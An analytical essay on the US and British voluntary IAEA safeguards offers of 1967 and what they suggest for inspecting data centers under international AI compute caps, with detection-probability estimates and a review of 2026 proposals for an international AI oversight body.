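- Japan's ambassador in Geneva said that Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules and feared that the treaty would freeze them. He thought inspectors should follow the flow of nuclear material and not demand to see every facility.

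American inspections would only have put American companies under the same rules that Japanese companies disliked. They would not have dealt with the rules themselves or with Gaja's worry about France.

Making inspection compulsory for every party would have removed the inequality, but the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors. In September 1967 Canada's representative at NATO said that, given the Soviet position, his government was prepared to reconsider its objection to the "discriminatory" article if the United States and Britain publicly committed to accepting safeguards on their own peaceful nuclear activities. At the same meeting the West German ambassador, Wilhelm Grewe, said that the planned offers made the American draft less objectionable.

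Johnson announced the offer on December 2, 1967. He said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. The offer covered more than 80 American reactors, according to a newspaper report from that week in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive.

Britain followed on December 4, when Frederick Mulley, the minister responsible for disarmament, told the House of Commons that it would allow similar safeguards, with exclusions only for national security. According to Hansard (1967), the parliamentary record, members asked whether France, the Soviet Union and China would do the same. Mulley thought France probably would not, and he could give no assurance about the others. He also declined to say which British plants would be open to inspection, since there would be time to settle that before the treaty came into force.

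### Praise, then deadlock

Italy's president, Giuseppe Saragat, welcomed Johnson's announcement at once. Brandt called it "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls".

NATO's ambassadors met four days after the speech and still could not agree on the inspection article. Grewe thought only one of three draft texts might work for Euratom, and even for that one he wanted political assurances, including one that safeguards would be "reciprocal and non-discriminatory". The Italian representative would not support any of the three.

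The best evidence that the offer changed minds is a letter that the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, sent to Johnson soon afterwards. Kiesinger welcomed the offer and later indicated to the American ambassador that his letter replaced a German memorandum of November 21. That memorandum had demanded, among other things, that countries refusing safeguards not share in the treaty's rights. Fisher had told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the Soviets would find this demand unacceptable and that the French would take it as a provocation.

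Kiesinger also accepted that the Soviet Union could not be expected to copy the American offer. West German companies competed with American ones, so it mattered less to them whether inspectors visited Soviet plants. This is somewhat encouraging for an AI leader considering an offer on its own, at least if the governments it wants to reassure are its allies and commercial rivals.

The deadlock ended in January 1968, when the Soviet Union accepted wording that let Euratom negotiate with the IAEA on behalf of its members. A West German spokesman called the new draft "quite remarkable progress" and said it meant the Euratom countries would go on controlling themselves. For the next few months the West German government pressed Washington mostly on other issues, such as the treaty's 25-year duration, nuclear blackmail and the future of NATO.

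Johnson gave his speech less than seven weeks before the new draft appeared, so it is difficult to tell which did more to quiet the German complaint. The allies had also known about the offer for months before he announced it, so some of its effect may have come earlier.

The Japanese reaction was cooler. In November an American team had told officials in Tokyo that the president was planning an offer, and that American industry would not object to IAEA inspection if inspection became general. The Japanese welcomed the plan but "were not entirely satisfied", according to the U.S. Department of State history. They still wanted a general review of the IAEA's rules once the treaty was in effect. By late November, before Johnson's speech, Japan had no strong objection to any of the three drafts.

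Australia also still objected after the offers. In April 1968 Prime Minister John Gorton raised so many reservations about the treaty with Rusk that Rusk compared them to everything the Germans had said, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Australia nuclear proliferation history*.

The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation nevertheless calls the two offers "instrumental" in winning over the main industrialized countries, citing public statements by West Germany, Japan and others. DTIRP makes the same claim in almost the same words, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation. An ally's public thanks are weak evidence of why it changed its position, and the bureau had reason to think well of an American policy. The older secret history was also an American account, but it was written for colleagues and quoted the cables. It suggests that the offers improved the mood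 in Bonn and Rome, while the wording on Euratom broke the deadlock.

### The objectors propose inspecting less

The NPT came into force in March 1970, and the IAEA's Board then set up a committee to work out what the new inspection agreements should contain. Nearly 50 governments took part. They soon faced a problem with the offers, because inspecting every eligible American and British plant would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget.

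The objecting countries would have paid part of the cost of inspections in nuclear-weapon states. The Australian Government's *Brief for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970) told its delegates that neither the IAEA's regular budget nor the countries without nuclear weapons should pay for these inspections. It also warned the delegates not to give the impression that Australia opposed them.

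Australia later led a group of countries in proposing a cheaper plan. The IAEA would fully inspect only plants that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition, and could apply lesser measures to the rest. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the plan, and the IAEA later used its two criteria in the United States. However, the American agreement left the IAEA to cover its own costs, which Australia had not wanted.

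Three of the governments that had complained most about inequality therefore supported inspecting only part of American and British industry. They had bargaining power at the time because they had signed the NPT (Italy in January 1969, West Germany in November 1969 and Japan in February 1970) but had not yet ratified it. They could have withheld ratification until they got inspections in every eligible plant.

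Their choice makes sense if their main concern was competition. A Japanese reactor builder wanted to know that its American rival's newest plant faced the same interruptions from inspections and the same risk of leaked trade secrets. Inspections at an ordinary American power station would have given it little assurance of that.

But the objectors also wanted to limit inspection at home. According to its brief, Australia wanted governments to be able to withhold design information that might harm their commercial interests, and it wanted safeguards to exempt uranium below some level of enrichment. A government with those aims had little interest in building up a large inspectorate, even one that would work largely in the United States. The Australian plan therefore shows that selective inspection can satisfy countries that mainly want to protect their own companies, but it is poor evidence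 about countries that want strict control of the leading powers.

### Ratification came before inspection

The dates make it possible to separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the inspections.

| Country | Signed the NPT | Ratified it | Time from ratification until the British agreement took effect | Time from ratification until the American agreement took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
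| Italy | January 1969 | May 1975 | 3 years 3 months | 5 years 7 months |
| West Germany | November 1969 | May 1975 | 3 years 3 months | 5 years 7 months |
| Japan | February 1970 | June 1976 | 2 years 2 months | 4 years 6 months |

All three countries ratified before the IAEA could inspect any plant under either agreement, so inspections under the offers can't have persuaded any of them to ratify. Japan ratified three months before the IAEA's Board approved the American text.

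In making the offers, Johnson and Mulley both said that their countries would admit inspectors once safeguards applied to the countries without nuclear weapons. The objectors had to go first and trust that the United States and Britain would follow. Britain took more than ten years to put its offer into effect, and the United States took thirteen. If the Senate had rejected the American agreement in 1980, Japan would still have had inspectors in its plants.

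The promise may have helped, but the Euratom countries' condition for ratifying was a satisfactory agreement between Euratom and the IAEA. In 1968 the European Commission informally recommended that they declare this condition when they signed. Belgium told Britain that it would wait for an agreement, and West Germany had already asked the United States to delay its own ratification for the same reason.

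Euratom, its members without nuclear weapons and the IAEA signed that agreement in April 1973. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg then ratified the NPT together on May 2, 1975, three days before the treaty's first review conference opened. They did not wait for the American offer, which took effect in 1980.

Domestic politics also affected ratification. Australia, which had designed the compromise on selective inspection, ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1973 after a change of government, according to the National Archives of Australia (2010).

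It also helped that these governments had other reasons to trust Washington. West Germany and Italy relied on the United States for their defense, and the United States had agreed to supply Euratom with nuclear fuel until 1995. Brazil or Indonesia would have less reason to accept permanent inspection of their data centers based on an American or Chinese promise to open some sites later.

### Centrifuge plants, where a promise was not enough

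In the early 1980s the same governments faced the problem of inspecting enrichment plants, where companies had much more valuable secrets to lose. Inspectors who get close to the centrifuges might learn how to build them, but from outside they can't rule out that the operator has rearranged the pipes to make bomb material.

Between 1980 and 1983, six countries with centrifuge technology worked with the IAEA and Euratom on how to inspect centrifuge plants. The talks, known as the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, included the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia. They settled on a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls each year. The visits would be frequent enough to discourage an operator from changing the pipework, but inspectors would spend little time near the machines.

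As nuclear-weapon states, Britain and the United States could have left their centrifuge plants off the lists of facilities they offered for inspection. But Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran their enrichment business jointly through Urenco, so unannounced visits to a Dutch plant but not a British one would have treated two parts of the same business differently. Japanese and Dutch plant owners also had reason to care whether their American competitor was under the same rules.

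The United States put its Portsmouth plant on the list in July 1983, soon after the talks ended, and inspectors' unannounced visits there were limited in the same way.

In 2022, the IAEA listed only ten facilities under safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024). Britain still had an enrichment plant on the list, as did France and China. Commercial rivalry does not explain all of these inspections. The IAEA inspects a Chinese plant because Russia, which supplied it, required this in the contract, according to Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013).

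The evidence that rivals insisted on equal inspection is partly circumstantial. It rests on who took part, when Portsmouth was listed, and the matching procedures. All three are consistent with competitors wanting inspectors in each other's plants at about the same time, and not being willing to settle for a promise like the one made in 1967.

A data center where a company trains its newest model is more like a centrifuge hall than an ordinary power reactor, because outsiders could learn a lot by inspecting it closely. Companies in Japan or France with advanced models of their own would probably want American sites under inspection before they let inspectors into theirs.

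### Governments the offers did not satisfy

India rejected the treaty for reasons that had little to do with commercial competition. Vikram Sarabhai, the head of its Atomic Energy Commission, told the American ambassador in February 1968 that the treaty was discriminatory because it did not limit the nuclear powers' arsenals. He also objected that it would deny India the full use of nuclear technology and leave China free to build more weapons, without assuring India of help against a Chinese attack.

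In February, American diplomats told India that the American and British offers should meet any concern about commercial discrimination. They admitted that they could not make safeguards compulsory for nuclear-weapon states without losing a country whose membership was essential, clearly meaning the Soviet Union. In April they mentioned Johnson's offer again to an Indian official who was preparing a paper on the treaty for a cabinet committee.

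That committee decided on April 18, 1968, that India should not sign. The American embassy attributed the decision entirely to domestic politics. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi saw no advantage in the treaty for India and did not believe the security assurances from Washington and Moscow. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* also documents her opposition. Inspections of nuclear facilities in the United States would not have made India any safer from China.

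Romania, by contrast, asked for controls on the nuclear powers. In March 1968 its deputy foreign minister told American officials that the treaty should provide effective controls on both nuclear and non-nuclear states. The Americans replied that the United States had reduced the discrimination by offering to accept inspection, and that the Soviet Union would refuse a treaty with compulsory safeguards for all. Romania proposed its amendments anyway. It signed the NPT on the day the treaty opened for signature, without getting what it had asked for on inspections.

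Many parties to the NPT have called for fairer safeguards since the 1980s at the treaty's review conferences, held about every five years, according to Arms Control Wonk. The 1995 conference agreed that material the nuclear-weapon states moved from military to civil use should come under their voluntary offers as soon as practicable.

The 2010 conference went further. Action 30 of its final document called for wider use of safeguards in the civil plants of the five nuclear-weapon states, but under the existing voluntary agreements, "in the most economic and practical way possible", and within the IAEA's resources. Comprehensive safeguards would apply to the five only "once the complete elimination of nuclear weapons has been achieved". The conference adopted the document by consensus, so each of the five could have blocked anything stronger.

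The next two conferences, in 2015 and 2022, ended without an agreed final document. Hiroshima for Global Peace notes that the non-aligned countries again demanded full-scope safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states, meaning coverage like that of the comprehensive agreements, at the first preparatory meeting for the 2026 conference. That meeting took place in 2023, more than 55 years after Johnson's offer.

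Some of the states with nuclear weapons could live with more inspections, but hardly anyone wants to pay for them. Arms Control Wonk gives several estimates:

- In the 1990s the IAEA calculated internally that covering all civil nuclear activities in the five states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget.
- In 1996 the American laboratory Brookhaven considered about 875 locations in the five states and in India, Pakistan and Israel. It put the work at 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, when the IAEA's requirement at the time was 8,200.

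The IAEA selected no American facilities for inspection under the US voluntary offer from 1990 to 1993 because it lacked the money, according to DTIRP, and the United States reimbursed it for inspections after they resumed in 1994. Under Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the IAEA from 1997 to 2009, the policy was to add inspections in nuclear-weapon states only if they brought a specific benefit or a member state paid for them.

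At the IAEA Board's June 2013 meeting, one governor urged all five states to widen their offers, especially to enrichment and reprocessing plants. He also complained that contributions from individual states threatened the inspectors' independence. But the Board could not agree on a regular budget for the next year, let alone one large enough to pay for more inspections without those contributions. Developing countries with few nuclear plants had little reason to vote for a bigger safeguards budget, even though many supported equal inspection in principle.

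Arms Control Wonk concludes that wider safeguards in the five states would only somewhat ease the complaint about fairness, because most countries without nuclear weapons care far more about disarmament. Adding inspectors would probably not win over the governments that are withholding support from other nuclear agreements.

### What would have happened without the offers

The offers addressed a fairly narrow objection, that inspection would put companies in other industrialized countries at a disadvantage against American and British ones. They met none of the demands of governments that objected to other countries' nuclear weapons or to those countries' power over the rules.

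There is good evidence that the offers reduced the commercial complaint. The objecting states helped design the limited inspections, and after 1971 they were ready to ratify without seeing any carried out. It is less certain that any of them would have stayed out of the NPT without the offers. West Germany would still have wanted its Euratom agreement and American security guarantee, and it might well have joined once it had both. Canada's statement of September 1967 comes closest to proof that the offers were needed, since it tied acceptance of the inspection article directly to public American and British promises. But Canada was already more willing to compromise than Italy or West Germany.

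Johnson's offer may have mattered more in Washington than in Bonn. On December 5, 1967, three days after the speech, a senior State Department official proposed replacing the compulsory inspection article with a statement that safeguards were desirable. He thought the article made the treaty more discriminatory, added only marginal assurance and was damaging relations with West Germany and Italy. Fisher's agency opposed the change, arguing in part that the president had just made a public offer. Without that offer, the case for dropping compulsory inspection would have been stronger, and the NPT might have come into force with no inspection duty for anyone.

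## What selective inspection could detect under a compute cap

Inspectors can reassure a commercial competitor by visiting a few plants, but checking a compute cap would be harder because a country could break it anywhere on its territory. A voluntary offer places no limits on activity outside the sites that inspectors visit.

The United States could make plutonium for warheads outside the South Carolina vault that the IAEA inspects without violating its agreement with the agency. But if a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a single larger run in any data center would put the country in breach. Inspectors who found no violations at ten sites could vouch for those sites, but other governments would want to know about the whole country.

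*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that IAEA safeguards designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In each known case, the weapons program was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. The strongest inspection systems, such as comprehensive safeguards combined with an additional protocol, have had no known major failure. That record is encouraging, but it rests on only a few known attempts to cheat.

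### Forty data centers and six visits a year

In this hypothetical example, a state has 40 large data centers. It lists 36 and excludes the other 4 on national-security grounds. Each year, inspectors visit 6 of the 36, chosen at random. Assume, generously, that a visit always reveals a breach, even one that happened months earlier.

If the breach is at a listed site, inspectors have a 6/36, or 16.7 percent, chance of finding it within a year. They have a (5/6)³, or 58 percent, chance of missing it three years running, and so a 42 percent chance of finding it within three years. If the breach is at one of the four excluded sites, inspectors will never find it, however many inspections they make.

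Whether a 16.7 percent chance of being caught deters a government from cheating depends on the penalty. On average, a government benefits from cheating for one year unless the harm from being caught is more than five times the gain from cheating undetected. No penalty can deter cheating at an excluded site, because inspectors have no chance of detecting it there.

More visits help only at the listed sites. The table gives the chance that inspectors find a breach within three years.

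| Visits a year | Breach at a listed site | Breach equally likely at any of the 40 sites | Breach at an excluded site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42% | 38% | 0 |
| 12 | 70% | 63% | 0 |
| 36 | 100% | 90% | 0 |

The middle column describes a company that breaks the cap without telling its government. The company has no say over which sites the government excludes, so the breach could be anywhere. Doubling the six visits raises the chance of finding it from 38 to 63 percent. Adding the last four sites to the list while keeping six visits would raise the chance by less than one percentage point.

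A government that deliberately breaks the cap would do so at an excluded site, so 36 visits a year to listed sites would not catch it. If all 40 sites were listed, six visits a year would give inspectors a 15 percent chance of finding the breach in one year and a 39 percent chance in three, wherever it was. Rival governments would want a cap mainly to restrain each other, so listing every site matters more than the number of visits.

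The assumption that a visit reveals past breaches also matters a lot. If inspectors could catch a forbidden training run only while it was happening, and the run lasted a month, the chance of visiting the right listed site in the right month would be about 1.4 percent a year. Good records would therefore help inspectors more than a few extra visits.

Governments would also have information about excluded sites from satellites, leaks and intelligence. If these together gave a 20 percent chance each year of exposing a breach at an excluded site, the chance over three years would be 49 percent. That is slightly better than six random visits a year would achieve at the listed sites. The 20 percent is only a guess, though, and countries without strong intelligence agencies would depend on others for this information.

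### Checking 299 chips out of 100,000

Inspectors can detect missing chips in a data center by checking a small random sample. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips, but 1,000 of them are missing. Each chip that inspectors pick at random from the register has a 99 percent chance of being present, so the chance that every chip in a sample of n is present is about 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent when n reaches 299, so inspectors who check 299 chips have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

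An inspector would take a serial number from the register, go to the rack where the chip should be and check that the number on the chip matches. At two minutes a chip, 299 chips would take about ten hours, a small part of the 50 man-days a year that the American nuclear agreement allows at a power reactor.

If the inspectors in the earlier example had a 95 percent chance of noticing a gap at each site they visited, they would have a 40 percent chance of catching a breach at a listed site within three years. Perfect visits would raise that to 42 percent, so even very thorough chip counts would add little to the overall chance of detection while inspectors visited only six sites.

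The number of chips inspectors would have to check is roughly three divided by the share missing, and it hardly depends on the size of the site. If 100 of the 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 3,000.

This is a problem at the largest sites. One percent of a site with 1.5 million chips is 15,000 chips, enough to fill another large data center. To notice 1,000 missing chips there, inspectors would need about 4,500 checks, compared with 299 at the smaller site. The IAEA uses a fixed figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium, whatever the size of the plant. An AI agency would likewise need to decide how many missing chips matter, and then work out the sample for each site.

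That number would depend on the cap. At peak speed, 1,000 missing chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. But if 30 of the 36 listed sites were each missing 1,000, the 30,000 chips together could reach it in under six weeks. With losses at so many sites, inspectors who visited six of the 36 and checked 299 chips at each would almost certainly find a gap.

Checking the register against the racks only finds missing chips. An operator that wanted to exceed its site's limit might have more chips than it declared, so inspectors would also need to choose racks at random and check that the chips in them are in the register.

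### What inspectors need to learn under each cap

The three forms of cap would require inspectors to find out different things:

| Cap on | What inspectors need to establish | Would counting chips be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Each data center | The number and speed of the chips at the site, and where the site ends | Mostly |
| A whole country | The chips at every site, listed or not | Only with a complete list |
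| Each training run | What the chips computed, and whether several declared runs were parts of one | No |

The cap on each data center is the easiest to inspect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 paper that rates the readiness of 20 methods, lists physical inspection as deployable now. Under a voluntary offer, inspectors could therefore verify this cap at the listed sites without new technology.

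Governments would still have to agree on what counts as one data center. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of AI data centers, treats buildings as one site if they share a hardware owner or facility operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart. The buildings do not have to be on the same network. If a cap applied to each data center under that definition, a company with two campuses 15 kilometers apart could have twice the capacity of a company with one.

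Under a cap on total national compute, an agency could partly make up for an incomplete list by tracking chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. If the agency tracked every new chip to a monitored site, it would have to search only for chips that companies had bought before the agreement.

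Those older chips would soon be a small part of the total. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If total computing power grew at the same rate and nobody retired old chips, the chips from before the agreement would make up 40 percent of it after one year and 16 percent after two. Their shrinking share would help with a national limit that rose over time, but it would help less with a fixed limit on training runs, because a large enough group of old chips could still exceed it.

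A voluntary offer would not include tracking chips from the factory, so the agency would have no record of a chip shipped directly from there to an excluded site.

Remote location checks might help inspectors track chips that a company had already declared. A server sends a chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the software version feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. These checks could show that a chip was still in the right part of the world, but probably not that it was in the right building.

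The cap on training runs is the hardest to inspect, because the same 100,000 chips can spend a month answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The available methods differ widely in readiness:

- **Power meters** can already measure roughly how hard a site is working. No published study shows how often their readings would lead inspectors to mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.
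- **Software that classifies jobs** by their use of power, memory and networks has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Researchers have tested it only in systems where nobody was trying to fool it.
- **Meters inside chips** that count operations need between 18 months and four years of development, and then about four more years to spread widely.
- **Proof of training**, in which a developer saves snapshots of a model so that others can repeat parts of the run, also needs further research.

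A 95 percent accuracy rate would still leave inspectors with many false alarms. Suppose a site ran 1,000 jobs in a year, 10 of them large training runs, and the software misclassified 5 percent of each kind. It would probably flag 9 or 10 of the large runs, but also about 50 other jobs. Inspectors would have to investigate around 60 jobs, and five out of six would be harmless.

These ratings come from one author's reading of published work, so they may leave out secret progress by chip companies or intelligence agencies. They are still consistent with the view of Harack and colleagues that governments cannot yet verify rules on data-center computations.

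*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific design, which would put a device on every data connection between a data center and the outside world. As in the scheme of Harack and colleagues, inspectors would receive only short codes, or hashes, of the data that entered or left. They could later pick some hashes at random and have computers in a secure facility check the original data against them.

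The arithmetic is the same as for chips. If the operator misreported 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the site handled. Inspectors would therefore not need to examine all of a company's traffic.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built a demonstration device, but they expect one to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device is meant to stop anyone from sending the results of a secret computation out of the building unrecorded, though it would not directly prevent the computation itself. It works only if inspectors also make sure that there are no other connections, and it does not cover undeclared data centers.

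This limit applies to every method that monitors chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly argues that, under a research ban, checks on monitored chips cannot rule out work in secret data centers. Even perfect meters would make inspections at 36 sites more accurate but provide no information about the other 4.

### How many large data centers there are

Epoch AI's database, last updated on November 23, 2026, covers 99 AI data centers whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. It could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 19 hours at peak speed.

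The five largest sites account for 28 percent of the 15.7 gigawatts:

| Site | Owner | Power for computing | Capacity in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

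All five are in the United States, and excluding any one of them would seriously weaken a voluntary offer. A state could list 95 percent of its sites and still leave out much of its computing power, so the agency should judge a list by its share of capacity as well as its number of sites. Counting chips is also not enough. Amazon owns the hardware at New Carlisle and Oracle owns it at Abilene, but Epoch AI's names for the sites link them to Anthropic and OpenAI, so inspectors enforcing a limit on training runs would probably need records from the AI company as well as the owner.

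Visiting all of these sites would not require a huge staff. The nuclear agreement allows at most 50 man-days of inspection a year for a power reactor. At that rate, inspecting all 99 sites would take 4,950 man-days a year, or 16.5 man-years. Checking what the chips computed would take longer, and there must be more than 99 sites with over 10,000 chips. But the main obstacle to inspecting the biggest sites is getting permission.

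Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, so reports from those five companies would cover most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

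Epoch AI's database would be a useful check on an American list of sites. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, permits and satellite images, so it could notice if the government had left out a large one. In September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is a large share to find from public information, but more than half is still missing.

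Some of the rest is in smaller buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the database generally includes sites that will draw at least 100 megawatts when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but might miss smaller ones.

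The record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every 10 months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every 7. If both trends continued, a site of a given power capacity would hold about 40 percent more computing capacity each year, and a 10-megawatt site would hold twice as much after two years. Sites missed by satellites would then hold more computing capacity, even if satellites remained just as good at finding buildings.

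Even when outsiders find a site, they can measure it only roughly. About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate for an excluded site was 500 megawatts, the real figure could easily be from about 360 to 700 megawatts. Other governments might notice that the site was twice as big as a cap allowed, but not that it exceeded the cap by 20 percent. They would learn almost nothing about whether it was training a forbidden model.

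Any list would also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's ranking of November 6 put New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. The database updated 17 days later puts Colossus 2 first, with 300 more megawatts. Some of the difference may come from new estimates rather than new buildings. Still, an agency that revised its list once a year could easily miss one of the world's largest sites.

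The United States' share of new sites may also shrink. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) puts North America's share of the power planned for new data centers over 100 megawatts at 64 percent in the first half of 2026, down from 80 percent in 2025. Many of these proposed sites may never be built. American and Chinese voluntary offers would cover less of the world's computing power if more of it moved to the Gulf, Europe or Southeast Asia, although inspections would be compulsory there.

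Outsiders know much less about China's computing infrastructure. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI systems as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about that infrastructure is scarce. Most of the data centers that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States. One known Chinese site, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

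Chinese purchases are also hard to trace. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the country's computing power. The low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100 equivalents, nearly the capacity of Colossus 2. If Beijing offered a list of 36 data centers, other governments could not use export records to check whether it had left out 4 or 40.

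Ownership records have a similar gap elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count in which researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Most of those owners probably have nothing to hide, but an agency would have to find them before it could call a list complete.

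### Whether AI is too different from nuclear material

Critics of the nuclear comparison argue that inspections work for uranium because of physical properties that AI lacks. For example, border detectors can pick up radiation from uranium and plutonium, but chips emit nothing that distinguishes them from other electronics.

A more serious difference is that AI models can be copied. Someone who diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium has only that amount and still has to build a bomb. A developer that trains a forbidden model can copy it to other data centers, and taking away the original chips would not remove the copies. A 42 percent chance of finding a breach within three years is therefore less useful for AI than it would be for plutonium.

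The largest models take up terabytes, so unauthorized copying may be somewhat easier to notice than with smaller files. Limiting computing power is a better answer to copying. Harack and colleagues point out that computing power is a physical asset and easier to control than data or algorithms, and a cap is supposed to stop the training run before there is a model to copy. But that only works if inspectors find out about the run while it is still going on, and 100,000 chips at peak speed would need less than two weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations. Annual visits are too slow, so a voluntary offer would need meters or other continuous monitoring at the listed sites.

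The second difference is that AI has no equivalent of the 8 kilograms. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations is probably not much more dangerous than one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶, and using more compute when a model answers questions can improve its abilities without more training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

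Inspectors would not need to settle that question, though, because they would only measure computing against a limit that governments had set. The 8-kilogram figure is also an approximation that governments agreed on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise leaves to a separate analysis whether a technical rule makes anyone safer. The objection still applies to the cap itself, because accurate inspections would give people false confidence if the limit were in the wrong place.

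The third difference, improving efficiency, weakens a voluntary offer the most. The physics of a bomb does not change, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, matching a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. A cluster of 1,000 chips could do that in about 43 days at peak speed.

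A government that lowered the cap to keep up would have to worry about sites with 1,000 chips, which are far too small for satellites to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how well enforcement could monitor declared sites, track new chips and find hidden ones as the cap fell, and they conclude that finding hidden chips would fail first. They also compared eight sets of proposals and found that these focused more on declared sites than on the other two problems.

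Harack and colleagues designed their verification methods to keep working despite such progress. But inspectors would have to apply the methods to small data centers too, and a voluntary offer that listed only sites with 10,000 chips or more would exclude them.

Baker, who also led the work on *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, is more optimistic. He argues that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Governments have already let foreigners visit sensitive sites, for example, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He also notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

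His argument applies to AI training on large numbers of specialized chips. It depends on researchers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up an early, incomplete inspection system with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly. A voluntary offer could be that early system, but one copied from the American nuclear agreement would lack those powers. Only the state could add a data center to the list of sites open to inspection, so inspectors who suspected a breach at an unlisted site would have no right to go there.

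## What governments and AI companies have accepted so far

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly offered to let international inspectors into a data center. The two governments had made smaller commitments to each other since September, and several AI companies had promised to let outsiders test their models. Other governments had begun asking for an international body to check on AI developers.

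### The leaders' call and the Paris declaration

On September 21, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the UN in New York (President of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when models cross capability thresholds.

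Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Some reports counted 22 countries, but two of the leaders were Finnish and another was Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the first list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). India, Brazil and Indonesia were also missing.

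The signatories include Germany, Canada and Australia, which took part in the bargaining over American nuclear inspections half a century ago, and Estonia and Latvia, which protested in 2025 when the United States limited their chip imports. If the United States ever offered to open some of its data centers to inspection, these governments would probably read the terms closely.

The statement isn't binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to the Hindustan Times. Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a new UN body modeled on the IAEA, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He left the institution's form open because some governments distrust the UN, and he hopes the United States and China will join. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre also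 compared the proposed institution to the IAEA.

But the IAEA inspects Japan under a compulsory agreement and the United States under a voluntary one. The two leaders' reported remarks do not make clear which kind of agreement they would want for American data centers.

The organizers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause in AI development, InfoCom reports. Inspectors at their institution would therefore have no compute cap to enforce and would probably spend their time on companies' tests and safety procedures. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, endorsed the idea the same day in nearly the same words as the statement, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

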